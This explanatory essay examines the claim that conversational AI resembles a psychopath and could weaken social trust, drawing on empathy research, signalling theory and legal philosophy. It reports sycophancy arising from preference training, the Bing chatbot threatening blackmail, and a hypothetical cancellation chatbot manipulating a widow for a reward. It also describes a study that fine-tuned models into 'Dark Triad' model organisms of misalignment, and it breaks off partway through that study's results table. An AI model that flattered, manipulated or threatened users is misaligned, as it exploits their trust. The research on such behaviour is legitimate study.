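# The worry that AI is sociopathic and could undermine society

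## The argument in its strongest form

Some neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers worry that conversational AI resembles a sociopath, someone who understands other people's feelings but is unmoved by them and exploits them. ("Psychopathic" and "sociopathic" mean the same thing here.) In their view, the AI can work out what people feel and respond in fitting words, but it has no concern for them that would keep it from exploiting what it learns. They worry that if very many people use such systems, trust between people could weaken, as could the institutions that depend on it.

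### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Today's chatbots are built on such models. A model trained only to predict text converses poorly, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a common version, people compare candidate replies, developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using software, accounts and messages.

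Psychologists split empathy into parts. Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response, such as distress at their pain. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) adds a third, motivational empathy, which is the desire to help and is close to what other psychologists call empathic concern.

Psychopathy enters the argument because psychopaths are commonly thought to have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, which would explain how they charm and manipulate people for whom they feel nothing. However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that found deficits in both kinds of empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

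### The six steps

1. AI reads and voices emotion well.
2. It has no concern for others that would restrain it.
3. Companies train or deploy it for goals that manipulation can serve, such as approval, engagement, sales or finishing a task.
4. People respond to it as they do to people, and very many use it.
5. Trust and cooperation depend on signs of goodwill that are hard to fake.
6. Cheap imitation of those signs, and habits that people learn from machines, therefore damage cooperation and institutions.

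Manipulation here means influencing someone by getting round their judgement, for example through guilt, flattery or deception.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical. Researchers can check them with tests, details of how companies train their products, and experiments on users. Step 2 raises a philosophical question, whether a program could be concerned about anyone, and an empirical one, whether something else restrains it, such as rules its developers trained into it. The argument loses most of its force if those rules hold. Step 5 is mostly conceptual, a theory about how strangers come to trust each other. Step 6 is a prediction and the hardest step to test, because it concerns slow changes across a whole society.

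The argument does not depend on AI being malicious or conscious. Rewarding a system for approval can lead it to flatter people even if it has no aim of hurting anyone. If language models turned out to have feelings, step 2 would be weaker only if those feelings also restrained their behavior.

### How well the first four steps stand up

Step 1 has the most evidence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, in which the test-taker reads a short scene and picks, for example, the emotion a character most likely feels or the best way to deal with a crying colleague. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%. Multiple-choice questions about tidy written scenes measure knowledge about emotion more than skill with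 a real person. But the gap is large, and the models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, are older than today's.

Models also do well at voicing emotion, which is a separate skill. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared replies to patients. In 13 of them, raters judged the chatbot more empathic than the health professional, and the pooled difference was roughly two points on a ten-point scale. However, the raters saw only text, and none of them was the patient who had asked the question. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) comes closer to measuring the recipient's experience, since participants reported how they themselves felt after reading replies about verbal harassment. They felt more heard (5.43 versus 4.15 on average) and better able to cope after replies from language models than after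 replies from human experts.

People may like these replies so much because the models follow a recipe. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, marked each tactic used in 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. A typical model reply may open with sympathy. It then alternates between restating what the person said and validating their feelings, before moving on to advice and information. Versions of this template fitted 83–90% of the models' replies in the main sample and 60–83% in a second one. Human replies varied more, and people often mentioned a similar experience of their own, which the models in the main sample never did.

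Step 2 relies on the comparison with psychopaths. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) makes one of the strongest cases for this step. It argues that people know murder is wrong because they know what suffering feels like, and that this knowledge requires a body and a nervous system. On this view, an AI might act lovingly because its calculations favour it, but it could reverse course "in a single processing cycle" once the calculations changed. Stewart also quotes Lo and Ross, who call a language model "inherently sociopathic" relative to a typical human.

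This reasoning moves from the claim that feeling restrains people to the claim that only feeling can restrain anything, which doesn't follow. A cash machine has no concern for its customers and still pays out the right amount. Stewart could best reply that a cash machine can do very few things, whereas a language model can write almost anything, so its developers cannot list in advance everything it should refrain from. That seems right, but step 2 then depends on how reliable training is.

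The analogy also needs care because a psychopath's emotional machinery is damaged, while a language model, as Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, has none. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) did find something like the psychopath's profile in psychological tests, where models beat humans, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy but scored well below them on affective empathy. The low affective scores are hard to interpret, because tests of affective empathy usually ask people to report their feelings, and a model's answers may reflect only how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

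A lack of feeling also has its uses. Fabes and colleagues observe that people empathise less well when they are tired, defensive or upset, and that an AI is never any of these. Others hope that simulated empathy could avoid the human tendency to empathise more readily with one's own group. The same lack of feeling can therefore make an AI a patient listener or a ruthless one, depending a good deal on its goal (step 3).

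The training method described above already gives some cause for concern about AI systems' goals. Fabes and colleagues cite a study of five widely used assistants, all of which tended to match a user's apparent beliefs at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The study traced it to the people who compared replies and to the models that learned from them, because both sometimes rated a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a correct one. Sycophancy can therefore arise without anyone at the companies intending it.

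*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most telling experiment for step 4. In it, 492 German students took part in a 15-minute exchange of increasingly personal questions and answers. The partner's answers came either from real people, who had written them beforehand, or from a language model playing students it had made up. On emotional topics, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones. The researchers attributed this to the model's greater self-disclosure, although it had made up what it disclosed. When they told participants that the partner was an AI, closeness fell but did not disappear.

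Other studies also suggest that labels affect how people rate replies, though they differ on how much. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people rate a reply as less empathic once they hear that an AI wrote it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that raters still preferred the AI's replies when they knew who had written each one.

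Months of use can reveal a difference between user and companion that a 15-minute exchange cannot show. The user invests in the relationship and changes, and may well feel that the companion has changed too. But in ordinary products, Fabes and colleagues explain, the underlying model does not change. Only a set of files grows (past conversations, notes about the user, a description of the character), which the software feeds back into the model each time and which anyone with access can edit or delete.

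### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier connects these facts about individual users to society at large. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is trust in a particular person based on their character and intentions, from social trust, which is reliance on strangers and organisations because laws and other systems make their behaviour predictable. You might trust a friend to carry a package across town because you know them, but you can pay the post office to do it without knowing anything about its workers. Only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service.

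Schneier lists four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technology. He says the first two support interpersonal trust, while laws and technology support social trust because they still work among millions of strangers. For example, an Uber passenger and driver who have never met can trust each other because the app tracks them both and each will rate the other.

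People confuse the two kinds of trust because one word covers both. They think of a company as a friend when it is a service, and the company profits from the mistake. Schneier expects AI to make this far worse, because people will talk to it in ordinary language and so think of it as a person, and because a good personal assistant needs intimate information about its user. He calls such products "double agents" because they serve the user while also working for their corporate owners. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid a commission, not because it is the best one for the user, and a friendly conversation makes that harder to see. He adds that companies choose the human-like manner and could build something that feels more like a search engine.

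In a later column, also called *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) adds power as a reason for concern, because people will often have no choice but to rely on these systems. Both pieces are arguments and offer no measurements. Their main contribution is to attribute the motive for exploitation to the company, so the argument does not depend on the machine's psychology. Schneier says that AIs have no agency and that a human is always responsible for what they do. On this view, step 2 matters less than it first appears. A service that does not care about its customers is normal, and it is safe enough while laws hold its owner to account, but it becomes dangerous when customers trust it as they would a friend.

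### A worked example: faked warmth

Step 5 draws on signalling theory, the study of how people convince others of things they cannot see for themselves. A sign is convincing when honest people can bear the consequences of giving it and dishonest people cannot. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) gives the example of a used-car dealer who knows that the cars are bad and so cannot afford to offer a three-year guarantee.

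Warmth may work in a similar way, though evolutionary theorists have long seen a problem with this. If people trust anyone who blushes or cries, cheats who can blush without being kind will prosper until blushing is no longer a sign of kindness. One answer is that in humans the same emotion causes both the blush and the kindness, so a cheat cannot easily have one without the other. Language models break that connection, at least in writing, because they can produce sympathetic words without needing the emotion. They will also do this for a person who wants to seem kinder than they are.

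The numbers that follow are an illustration. Nobody has measured them. Suppose that trusting a stranger gains you 5 if they are honest and loses you 10 if they exploit you, while keeping your distance leaves you at 0. If a share *q* of strangers are exploiters, trusting one brings on average

5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

which is above zero only if *q* is under one third. Now suppose that 40% are exploiters. Trusting everyone would lose you 1 per stranger, so with nothing else to go on you would trust no one.

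Warmth can make trusting strangers worthwhile if it is hard to fake. Suppose that 60 of 100 strangers are honest and 40 are exploiters, and that 90% of the honest people but only 30% of the exploiters can show convincing warmth. That makes 54 warm honest people and 12 warm exploiters. Exploiters are then 12 of the 66 warm strangers, or 18%, which is well under a third. If you trust only the warm ones, you gain about 2.3 on average each time.

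Then exploiters get a tool that lets them fake warmth 90% of the time. Exploiters now make up 36 of the 90 warm strangers, or 40%, the same share as in the whole population. You can no longer use warmth to tell who is honest, and trusting warm strangers no longer benefits you on average. You also stop trusting the 54 honest people you used to trust, although they have done nothing differently. With these numbers, trust stops being beneficial once exploiters can fake warmth 67.5% of the time.

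The argument depends heavily on the 40% figure, though. If only 20% of strangers were exploiters, trusting everyone would still gain 2 per stranger on average, and faked warmth would make trust less profitable without ending it. There is some evidence that losing a signal does less harm where most people are already honest. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran trust games in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which players could pay to signal that they were trustworthy. They expected the signals to raise trust overall, but the signals did not, and in some conditions trust fell, apparently because many players with a reason to cheat behaved decently anyway.

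### What the example leaves out

The strangers in the example meet once and know nothing about each other. Real people have reputations, can check what someone tells them, and can punish a cheat or call on a court to do it. These correspond to three of Schneier's four supports for trust, and any of them could sustain trust after warmth has lost its value. Checking may be especially powerful. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), which models people who pretend to be something they are not, concludes that moderately accurate detection may keep such mimicry rare even when the stakes are as high as escaping a genocide. In that model, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics.

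Hiring is a real case in which AI made a sign that used to take effort easy to produce. Employers on the online labour platform Freelancer.com valued cover letters that responded closely to the job advertisement, which took effort to write before AI. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) models that market using data from before language models spread, then simulates what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, the ablest workers lose out as the honest stranger did in the earlier example, with the top fifth by ability hired 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often.

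The actual effect on the platform was milder. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI letter-writing tool there in April 2023. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool. But employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, and the researchers found no evidence of a change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages. The greater reliance on reputation may have hurt newcomers who didn't have one yet. Cover letters convey effort and ability, however, and signs of goodwill may be harder to replace with a score.

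The other half of step 6, about habits, has less evidence behind it so far. Fabes and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw an AI agent as more human tended to see humans as less human. They also suggest that an AI companion that is always patient could make people less willing to put effort into friends who are not, though they say this needs research.

The cases below test different steps of the argument. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's essay comparing AI with a psychopath tests step 2, as does an experiment that trained antisocial traits into language models. Christov-Moore and colleagues' warning that more capable AI would be ruthless by default concerns steps 2 and 3. Three cases test step 3 for different goals: approval for flattering chatbots, engagement for companion apps, and finishing a task for the AI agents that pressured software maintainers. Experiments on persuasion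 test step 4, and studies of trust between people when one side may be a machine test steps 5 and 6. Laws on AI that imitates human emotion, a subject close to that of Mustafa Suleyman's 2026 article, test whether governments can keep step 4 from leading to step 6 by adding the checks and penalties that the worked example leaves out.

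## Whether AI resembles a psychopath

In January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano published *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths* in the *Wall Street Journal*. He argues for a strong version of step 2, the claim that AI has no concern for others that would restrain it. He thinks AI lacks this concern because it lacks consciousness, so he proposes building conscious machines.

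### Graziano's case for conscious machines

In the central passage of his argument, which Futurism quotes, Graziano describes consciousness as "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" to make us empathetic and sociable. Without it, he writes, we "would necessarily be sociopaths". Chatbots can imitate a human mind but do not have this tool kit. Graziano thinks they need to grasp that the world is full of minds other than their own.

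Graziano uses his attention schema theory to explain why consciousness would make anyone kinder. In this theory, the brain monitors and controls its own attention using a simplified model of attention. Graziano holds that this model leads us to believe we have inner experience. We also apply such a model to other people. If a colleague keeps glancing at the door, you take her to be aware of something out there. The software company AE Studio worked with Graziano on research that partly led to his essay. AE Studio's *What's Consciousness?* completes the explanation by adding that people who believe others have experiences like their own are more inclined to cooperate with them and less inclined to exploit them.

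Graziano proposes a behavioural test for machine consciousness because nobody can observe it directly. In Alan Turing's test, a person tries to work out whether they are talking to a human or a computer. Graziano's version gives that task to the computer. He reasons that a machine that can tell the difference understands how conscious minds interact. He called the chatbots of early 2023 "essentially toys", but warned of a possible crisis within one to five years, once sociopathic machines could make decisions that matter.

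The test can't rule out psychopathy, because telling a person from a machine takes cognitive empathy, which psychopaths are commonly thought to have. A program that only counted word frequencies might also pass. The test makes more sense under Graziano's theory, which holds that being conscious is largely a matter of having the right kind of model. But even then, passing would show that the machine is conscious, not whether it is kind.

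The remedy has a similar gap, because human psychopaths are conscious. Even if every mind without consciousness is a sociopath, it doesn't follow that giving a machine consciousness would stop it being one. Graziano's later views widen the gap. In a podcast that PRISM's *Michael Graziano* summarises, he says that language models already have some pieces of consciousness but lack the stable, automatic self-model that people have. He also thinks they almost certainly have no genuine emotions, because they have no autonomic nervous system (the nerves that control heartbeat, sweating and so on). If engineers supplied only the self-model, the machine would know that it and other people had minds, but it would feel nothing for them. This is closer to the popular idea of a psychopath than any AI on sale today. Graziano could reply that he regards conscious AI only as the safer option, and that a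 machine that models other minds could at least cooperate because it understood them, whereas present systems merely comply.

Others think making AI conscious is a bad bet. *AI and Consciousness* points out that richly conscious AI systems would deserve rights, including a right to shape their own development, perhaps against our interests. Making AI safer this way would therefore mean losing the right to control it. It may also be impossible. *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad Bad Idea*, published in Nautilus, argues that consciousness is probably rooted in living things' drive to stay alive, in which case no algorithm will produce it, though the article concedes that this may be wrong.

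### Whose purposes?

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes the same comparison without a theory of consciousness or a plan to build one. In an article for The Conversation, she sets three conditions for genuine empathy. The first is feeling what the other person feels. The second is feeling it because they do, and in a way that suits their situation better than one's own, which rules out two parents sharing their joy at a child's progress. The third is at least a rudimentary awareness that the feeling concerns someone else, which rules out small children who cry because another child is crying. AI feels nothing, so it fails the first condition and the other two don't apply.

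AI can still recognise emotions and imitate an empathic response, and this imitation can be used to manipulate people. Misselhorn thinks this makes AI resemble "what common sense calls a psychopath". But she adds that psychopaths choose their own purposes, a difference Graziano's essay misses, while designers give AI systems theirs, such as keeping a driver calm, selling a product or winning a vote.

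Misselhorn objects to empathetic AI even when its purposes are good, as in care homes and psychotherapy. She argues that people who suffer have a claim to be heard by someone who can really understand them, and that giving them a machine treats it as unimportant whether anyone is listening. She also says that devices which appear to have feelings are always somewhat manipulative, because they trigger reactions that people can't control, even when they know the device feels nothing.

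Misselhorn's second claim seems too strong. Sad films also move people who know that the actors are fine, and few would call the films manipulative for that reason alone. The case is different when a company uses the reaction to get lonely users to pay for a premium level, which is one of her own examples. Her first claim, about respect, may well be right, but it doesn't depend on comparing AI with a psychopath.

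### Nerantzi's amoral calculators

*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025), by the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi, is the most careful defence of the analogy. She took her title from a popular article, Mind Matters' *All AI's Are Psychopaths* (2020), which complains that AI, unlike any small child, never asks why. Nerantzi begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also knows emotions through words, though it has been trained on far more text than Abbott read.

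Nerantzi claims that AI, like a psychopath, lacks moral emotions and is good at finding means to an end, though she does not think that AI is literally a psychopath.

Nerantzi's clinical starting point is the checklist of the forensic psychologist Robert Hare, the usual test for psychopathy in adults. Some of its 20 items concern a person's feelings and dealings with others, such as superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying and lack of remorse. Others concern how the person has lived, such as impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and many short marriages. Researchers find that the items fall into two broad groups, emotional detachment and antisocial behaviour. Clinical psychopaths score very high on both. Nerantzi means "subclinical" psychopaths, who are equally detached but only mildly antisocial. They lead fairly normal lives and may do well in white-collar jobs,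 especially in finance.

Moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, are those tied to other people's interests. Nerantzi argues that people rely on them both to judge what is wrong and to avoid doing it, and part of her evidence comes from psychopaths. In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair and colleagues asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry. Some replied that it is not socially acceptable. They knew the rule but treated it as etiquette, like a rule against talking in class.

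For the second property, Nerantzi relies on the approach that a leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, calls standard. The designer gives the system a goal, and the system picks the action it expects to achieve that goal best. Economists have long used a similar figure in their models, *homo economicus*, a perfectly rational and selfish person whom several writers have likened to a psychopath. An agent like this will do whatever works, including blackmailing its opponent if its goal is to win at chess and blackmail would help.

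She grants a good many differences, and the most important ones fit in a small table.

| | Subclinical psychopath | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral emotions | Could in principle have them, but has a deficit | Has none, because it is not known to feel anything |
| Finding means to ends | Intact | Intact |
| Source of goals | The person's own | Defined in advance by someone else |
| Consciousness | Yes | Not enough evidence |
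| Ability to suffer punishment | Yes, though some studies suggest a higher tolerance of pain | None known |

The third row poses some difficulty for Nerantzi. She describes both psychopaths and AI agents as rational calculators of their own interest, yet she also says that an AI agent cannot choose or reassess its goals. A chess program that resorted to blackmail would be pursuing a goal somebody gave it rather than its own interest. Her textbook model of AI also fits some systems better than others. It fits an AI agent that developers rewarded for finishing tasks better than a chatbot that learned to continue text and then to write what raters preferred, since such a chatbot is not obviously calculating the best route to anything.

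### Who takes the blame

Nerantzi is mainly interested in what the comparison implies about responsibility. Courts currently hold psychopaths criminally responsible because they are not deluded and know what the law forbids. Some philosophers think this is unfair, because someone who can only parrot moral language cannot respond to moral reasons. Others, following T. M. Scanlon, say that a man who can see that his action would injure you and gives this no weight has made exactly the kind of judgement for which we blame people.

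Most scholars say with little hesitation that AI can't be responsible for the harm it causes, partly because it has no moral emotions and partly because punishment means nothing to something that can't suffer.

Nerantzi points out that these attitudes are hard to reconcile. If the lack of moral emotions is a good reason not to blame AI, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths. If we keep convicting psychopaths, the lack of moral emotions cannot be what exempts AI from criminal law. Even then, she acknowledges, other differences between AI and psychopaths could justify treating them differently. She does not say which course we should take, but thinks the choice depends on whether the purpose of criminal law is to tell the truth about who deserves blame or to help people cooperate.

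Blaming the machine probably wouldn't prevent any harm to society. Nerantzi notes that even some scholars who think the law could treat AI as criminally responsible concede that we would gain nothing by punishing it. A company, however, can lose money, and its managers can go to prison, so the psychopath analogy gives no reason to give up Schneier's view that a human is always responsible for what an AI does.

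### No machinery to damage

Fabes and colleagues point out that a language model has no emotional machinery to damage. This weakens the analogy because much of the argument's evidence comes from people. Blair's review, which they discuss, shows that cognitive and affective empathy can occur separately in a human brain, but not what happens in a system that never had affective empathy.

Evidence from humans can mislead us about AI. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who became emotionally numb after a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe. Elliott took irrational risks and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment, rather than becoming a cold and efficient schemer. If a language model were like a person without emotions, you might expect it to be as helpless as Elliott, and it isn't. Something other than emotion guides its choices, so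 studies of people who have lost their emotions don't predict its behaviour well.

The link between brain damage and indifference is also less clear than it once seemed. Nerantzi cites a theory that a network centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, generates moral emotions, and that damage to this network makes psychopathic behaviour more likely. *Brain damage linked to "pseudopsychopathy" may not reduce the will to empathize* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of patients with damage to this region. They chose tasks that call for empathy as often as healthy adults did, and as often as patients with injuries elsewhere in the brain. They seem to have remained willing to empathise, even if they were worse at it.

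Nerantzi answers that the cause makes no difference. Whether an agent's moral emotions failed to develop or were never possible, it doesn't have them, so guilt will not stop it from hurting you. This is correct, but it supports only the claim that one particular restraint is missing. Predictions about how AI will behave need evidence about AI.

Some of that evidence suggests that "none" is too simple. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* suggests that a model might develop such representations because training pushes it to act like a character with human traits, and imitating human emotions may help it do so. According to The Transmitter's *What can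 AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, research suggests that Claude's equivalents of emotions help it solve complex problems. These findings do not establish that Claude feels anything, or that any of these representations reliably plays the role of guilt.

A kinder view is that AI has learned sympathetic words from people and passes on a blend of them, and that the comfort was real when people first wrote it down. APS Observer's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* notes that AI replies to painful stories resemble the techniques taught in counselling programmes. In Dartmouth's *Quoted* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton says that people are getting "a synthesis of human empathy" from AI. We don't call counsellors psychopaths for using a technique when they are too tired to feel much sympathy. But we can usually assume that a counsellor wouldn't use the same technique to cheat us, and with a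 model we have to find out whether it would.

### Motives and clean records

A psychopath wants money, status and excitement. As far as anyone knows, a language model has no life that these could improve, and it does not get bored between conversations. At least six of the 20 items on Hare's checklist, including juvenile delinquency and many short marriages, make no sense when applied to software. Nerantzi can set most of these aside because they belong to the antisocial half of the checklist, where her subclinical psychopath scores low. Grandiosity is harder for her to set aside because it is grouped with detachment.

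Defenders of the analogy have a better reply about self-interest: an assigned goal can do the same damage. If a company rewards a chatbot for sales, the chatbot's lack of any personal interest in the money doesn't protect the customer. I think we should accept this reply, but it brings the analogy much closer to Misselhorn's version, in which the AI serves someone else's purposes.

 

Even that version is slightly too simple, because designers don't fully control a model's purposes either, as sycophancy shows. A psychopath's aims are part of the person, whereas a company can retrain a model that has picked up a bad aim, if it notices the problem and wants to fix it.

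Many people with psychopathic traits live within the law, so a lack of remorse or other moral emotion cannot be enough to make an agent dangerous. Some can also describe what they are missing, as Abbott did, and Nerantzi cites philosophers who argue that empathy is not the only route to moral understanding. An AI might likewise follow a rule without feeling anything. Psychology Today's *Are AIs Really Psychopaths?* gives the example of a self-driving car that sacrifices its driver to save children because it is programmed to.

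The defenders reply that law-abiding psychopaths stay out of trouble because they would dislike prison or want to keep their jobs. A model has nothing like this to lose, and Nerantzi herself wonders what punishment could mean to an agent that doesn't care about its own suffering. Abbott also shows that someone can understand their own deficit and still commit crimes. This reply seems right, and it means that a model's restraint has to come from its training or from an owner who has something to lose.

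### Is there such a thing as a psychopath?

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* questions the diagnosis itself, which both sides have so far taken for granted. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes him as saying that experiments have refuted or failed to support "virtually every single claim about psychopathy". In empathy experiments, he writes, people with the diagnosis are "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls". He says much the same about their supposedly shallow emotions, based on measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. Even the serial killer Ted Bundy, often described as the perfect psychopath, had delusions, low self-esteem and a history of substance misuse.

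Cooperman is not sure she believes Larsen. The tests may be too crude to tell real empathy from a good imitation, and she doubts that many genuine psychopaths are eager to take part in studies and be candid. "Entirely indistinguishable" is also hard to reconcile with the two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy. Larsen may be right that the popular picture is a myth, but psychopaths may still have some deficit in empathy.

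If he is right, the cold mimic who reads other people's feelings but has none is a fictional character, and AI might fit that description better than any human has. The comparison could still be apt, but its defenders would lose their evidence about how such a character behaves. They would also have a problem with step 2. If people who do terrible things respond to suffering much as everyone else does, then feeling another person's pain restrains people less than Graziano and Stewart suppose, and its absence in AI matters less.

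### A character with no actor behind it

Psychopathy is a disorder of personality, and it is not clear that a language model has a personality. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. Its instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant plausibly would. The part can change as the conversation develops. When Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot threatened blackmail and declared its love. The paper's explanation is that the novels and film scripts models are trained on are full of love triangles and rogue machines, so a conversation that drifts in that direction will lead the model to play a jilted lover or a rogue machine.

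Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and answers truthfully about it. A model asked to play does not settle on an object at the start. It makes each answer consistent with the previous ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names something that fits. If the user regenerates that final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. They think the same is true of character. At any moment the model could continue as any of the characters that fit the conversation so far, and there is no "true" one underneath. Because it is "role-play all the way down", on this view, users who get a model to behave monstrously have not uncovered its secret agenda.

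This is a serious problem for the view that a chatbot's friendly manner hides a psychopath. It is less of a problem for the rest of the argument, as the same paper explains. If a chatbot can send email, it can do much the same harm, such as defrauding someone, whether it really acts for itself or only plays a character that does.

The objection also applies most directly to models before fine-tuning, which Shanahan and colleagues chose to discuss. Developers work hard to make a model keep to one character. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that characters set up by a simple prompt tend to break down over a long conversation or a change of scene, but that further training can make them more stable. One project did this with a dataset covering 4,000 characters. A commercial chatbot therefore probably has something closer to a stable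 personality than the game of 20 questions suggests, though its maker chose that personality and users can sometimes dislodge it.

A personality questionnaire can't settle whether the stable part of a model is psychopathic, because the answers may reflect whichever character the model is playing. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, in which researchers first restate the theory of a disorder in terms that don't assume a body or inner experience, and then find the corresponding processes inside the model. The paper argues that earlier studies had not done this. Anyone claiming that an AI is literally psychopathic would have to meet a similar standard, and neither Graziano nor Nerantzi tries to.

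### Without the label

The worry can be described without the word "psychopath". Suppose a subscription service uses a chatbot to handle cancellations, and its developers reward the chatbot whenever a customer decides to stay. A customer says she is leaving because her husband has died and she can't face the account they shared. The chatbot can recognise grief and reply gently. It might close the account at once, or it might say that many widows find comfort in keeping things as they were. The second reply could earn the reward, and as far as anyone knows the chatbot would feel no shame at sending it.

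This example requires that the reward favours exploiting her, that training has not given the chatbot a rule against this that holds in the situation, and that nobody at the company is checking. An outsider with access could investigate all three conditions. The chatbot need not be selfish, have a stable personality or fit Hare's checklist, and the example would still work if Larsen were right that psychopaths don't exist.

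The label tends to get in the way of that investigation. It leads people to look for the danger in what the machine is, whether a hidden character or, for Graziano, a missing consciousness. It also makes the problem seem permanent, although the developers in this example could stop rewarding the chatbot for keeping grieving customers. The comparison is still useful as a warning to users, who may otherwise take gentle words as a sign that someone is looking out for them. Nerantzi cites another practical use, a proposal that researchers study subclinical psychopathy closely enough to avoid building it into advanced AI by accident.

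## An experiment that trained antisocial traits into language models

That proposal aimed to keep psychopathic traits out of AI. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained such traits into language models to study the result. AI researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. "Misalignment" is behaviour that goes against what a system's developers, or people in general, would want.

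### The human half

Psychologists use the term Dark Triad for three traits that often occur together: narcissism (grandiosity and a sensitive ego), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation with flexible morals), and psychopathy, which here means the subclinical kind that Nerantzi compares with AI. People who score high on these traits tend to pursue their own advantage and to accept, or even cause, harm to others in the process.

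Lulla and colleagues were especially interested in affective dissonance, which means having the wrong emotional reaction to someone else's suffering, such as enjoying it. Someone who merely lacks affective empathy would feel nothing on seeing a colleague humiliated, but someone with affective dissonance would be pleased.

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 318 adults online and gave them questionnaires on the Dark Triad and on empathy. Participants also played several games. In one, they earned money by pumping up a virtual balloon but lost the money if it burst. In another, they could send a message to a less informed player, and in three of the six rounds a lie would earn them money at that player's expense. They also read 20 moral dilemmas and said whether they would take the harmful action described. In half of these the harm served a greater good, and in the other half it was unacceptable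 even when judged by its consequences. Because of technical problems, only 277 people had complete data.

People with less affective empathy and more affective dissonance scored higher on the Dark Triad. For psychopathy, the researchers' statistical model predicted about half of the variation between people using only age, sex and the two affective scores from the empathy questionnaire. The games and dilemmas added nothing, so this result mostly shows that scores on one questionnaire predict scores on another. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more willing to do harm for a greater good. Narcissism seemed to be associated with lying and with high cognitive empathy, but the model for narcissism did worse than guessing the average for everyone.

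The researchers conclude that affective dissonance is the central deficit connecting the three traits. It was the strongest predictor of the overall Dark Triad score. But in the network analysis, which should have confirmed that it was central, it ranked third, behind psychopathy itself and affective resonance (sympathy and concern for others).

### Thirty-six answers

Study 2 used seven models, all now well behind the best: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of each, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned them only on completed personality questionnaires. Each training example paired a statement, such as "It is wise to flatter important people", with the response that would score highest for the trait, in this case strong agreement. There were 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although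 OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy examples for its models.

The researchers also trained a "dark" version of each model on all three sets together, and four "light" versions of each on the same statements with the opposite answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models. They tested each one five times on the empathy questionnaire, the moral dilemmas, the deception scenarios and a Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training data.

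The table shows the average results for the three single-trait versions. Questionnaire scores run from 1 to 5. The empathy questionnaire appears to score affective dissonance in reverse, so a lower score means more pleasure at other people's suffering.

| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism | Trained on psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
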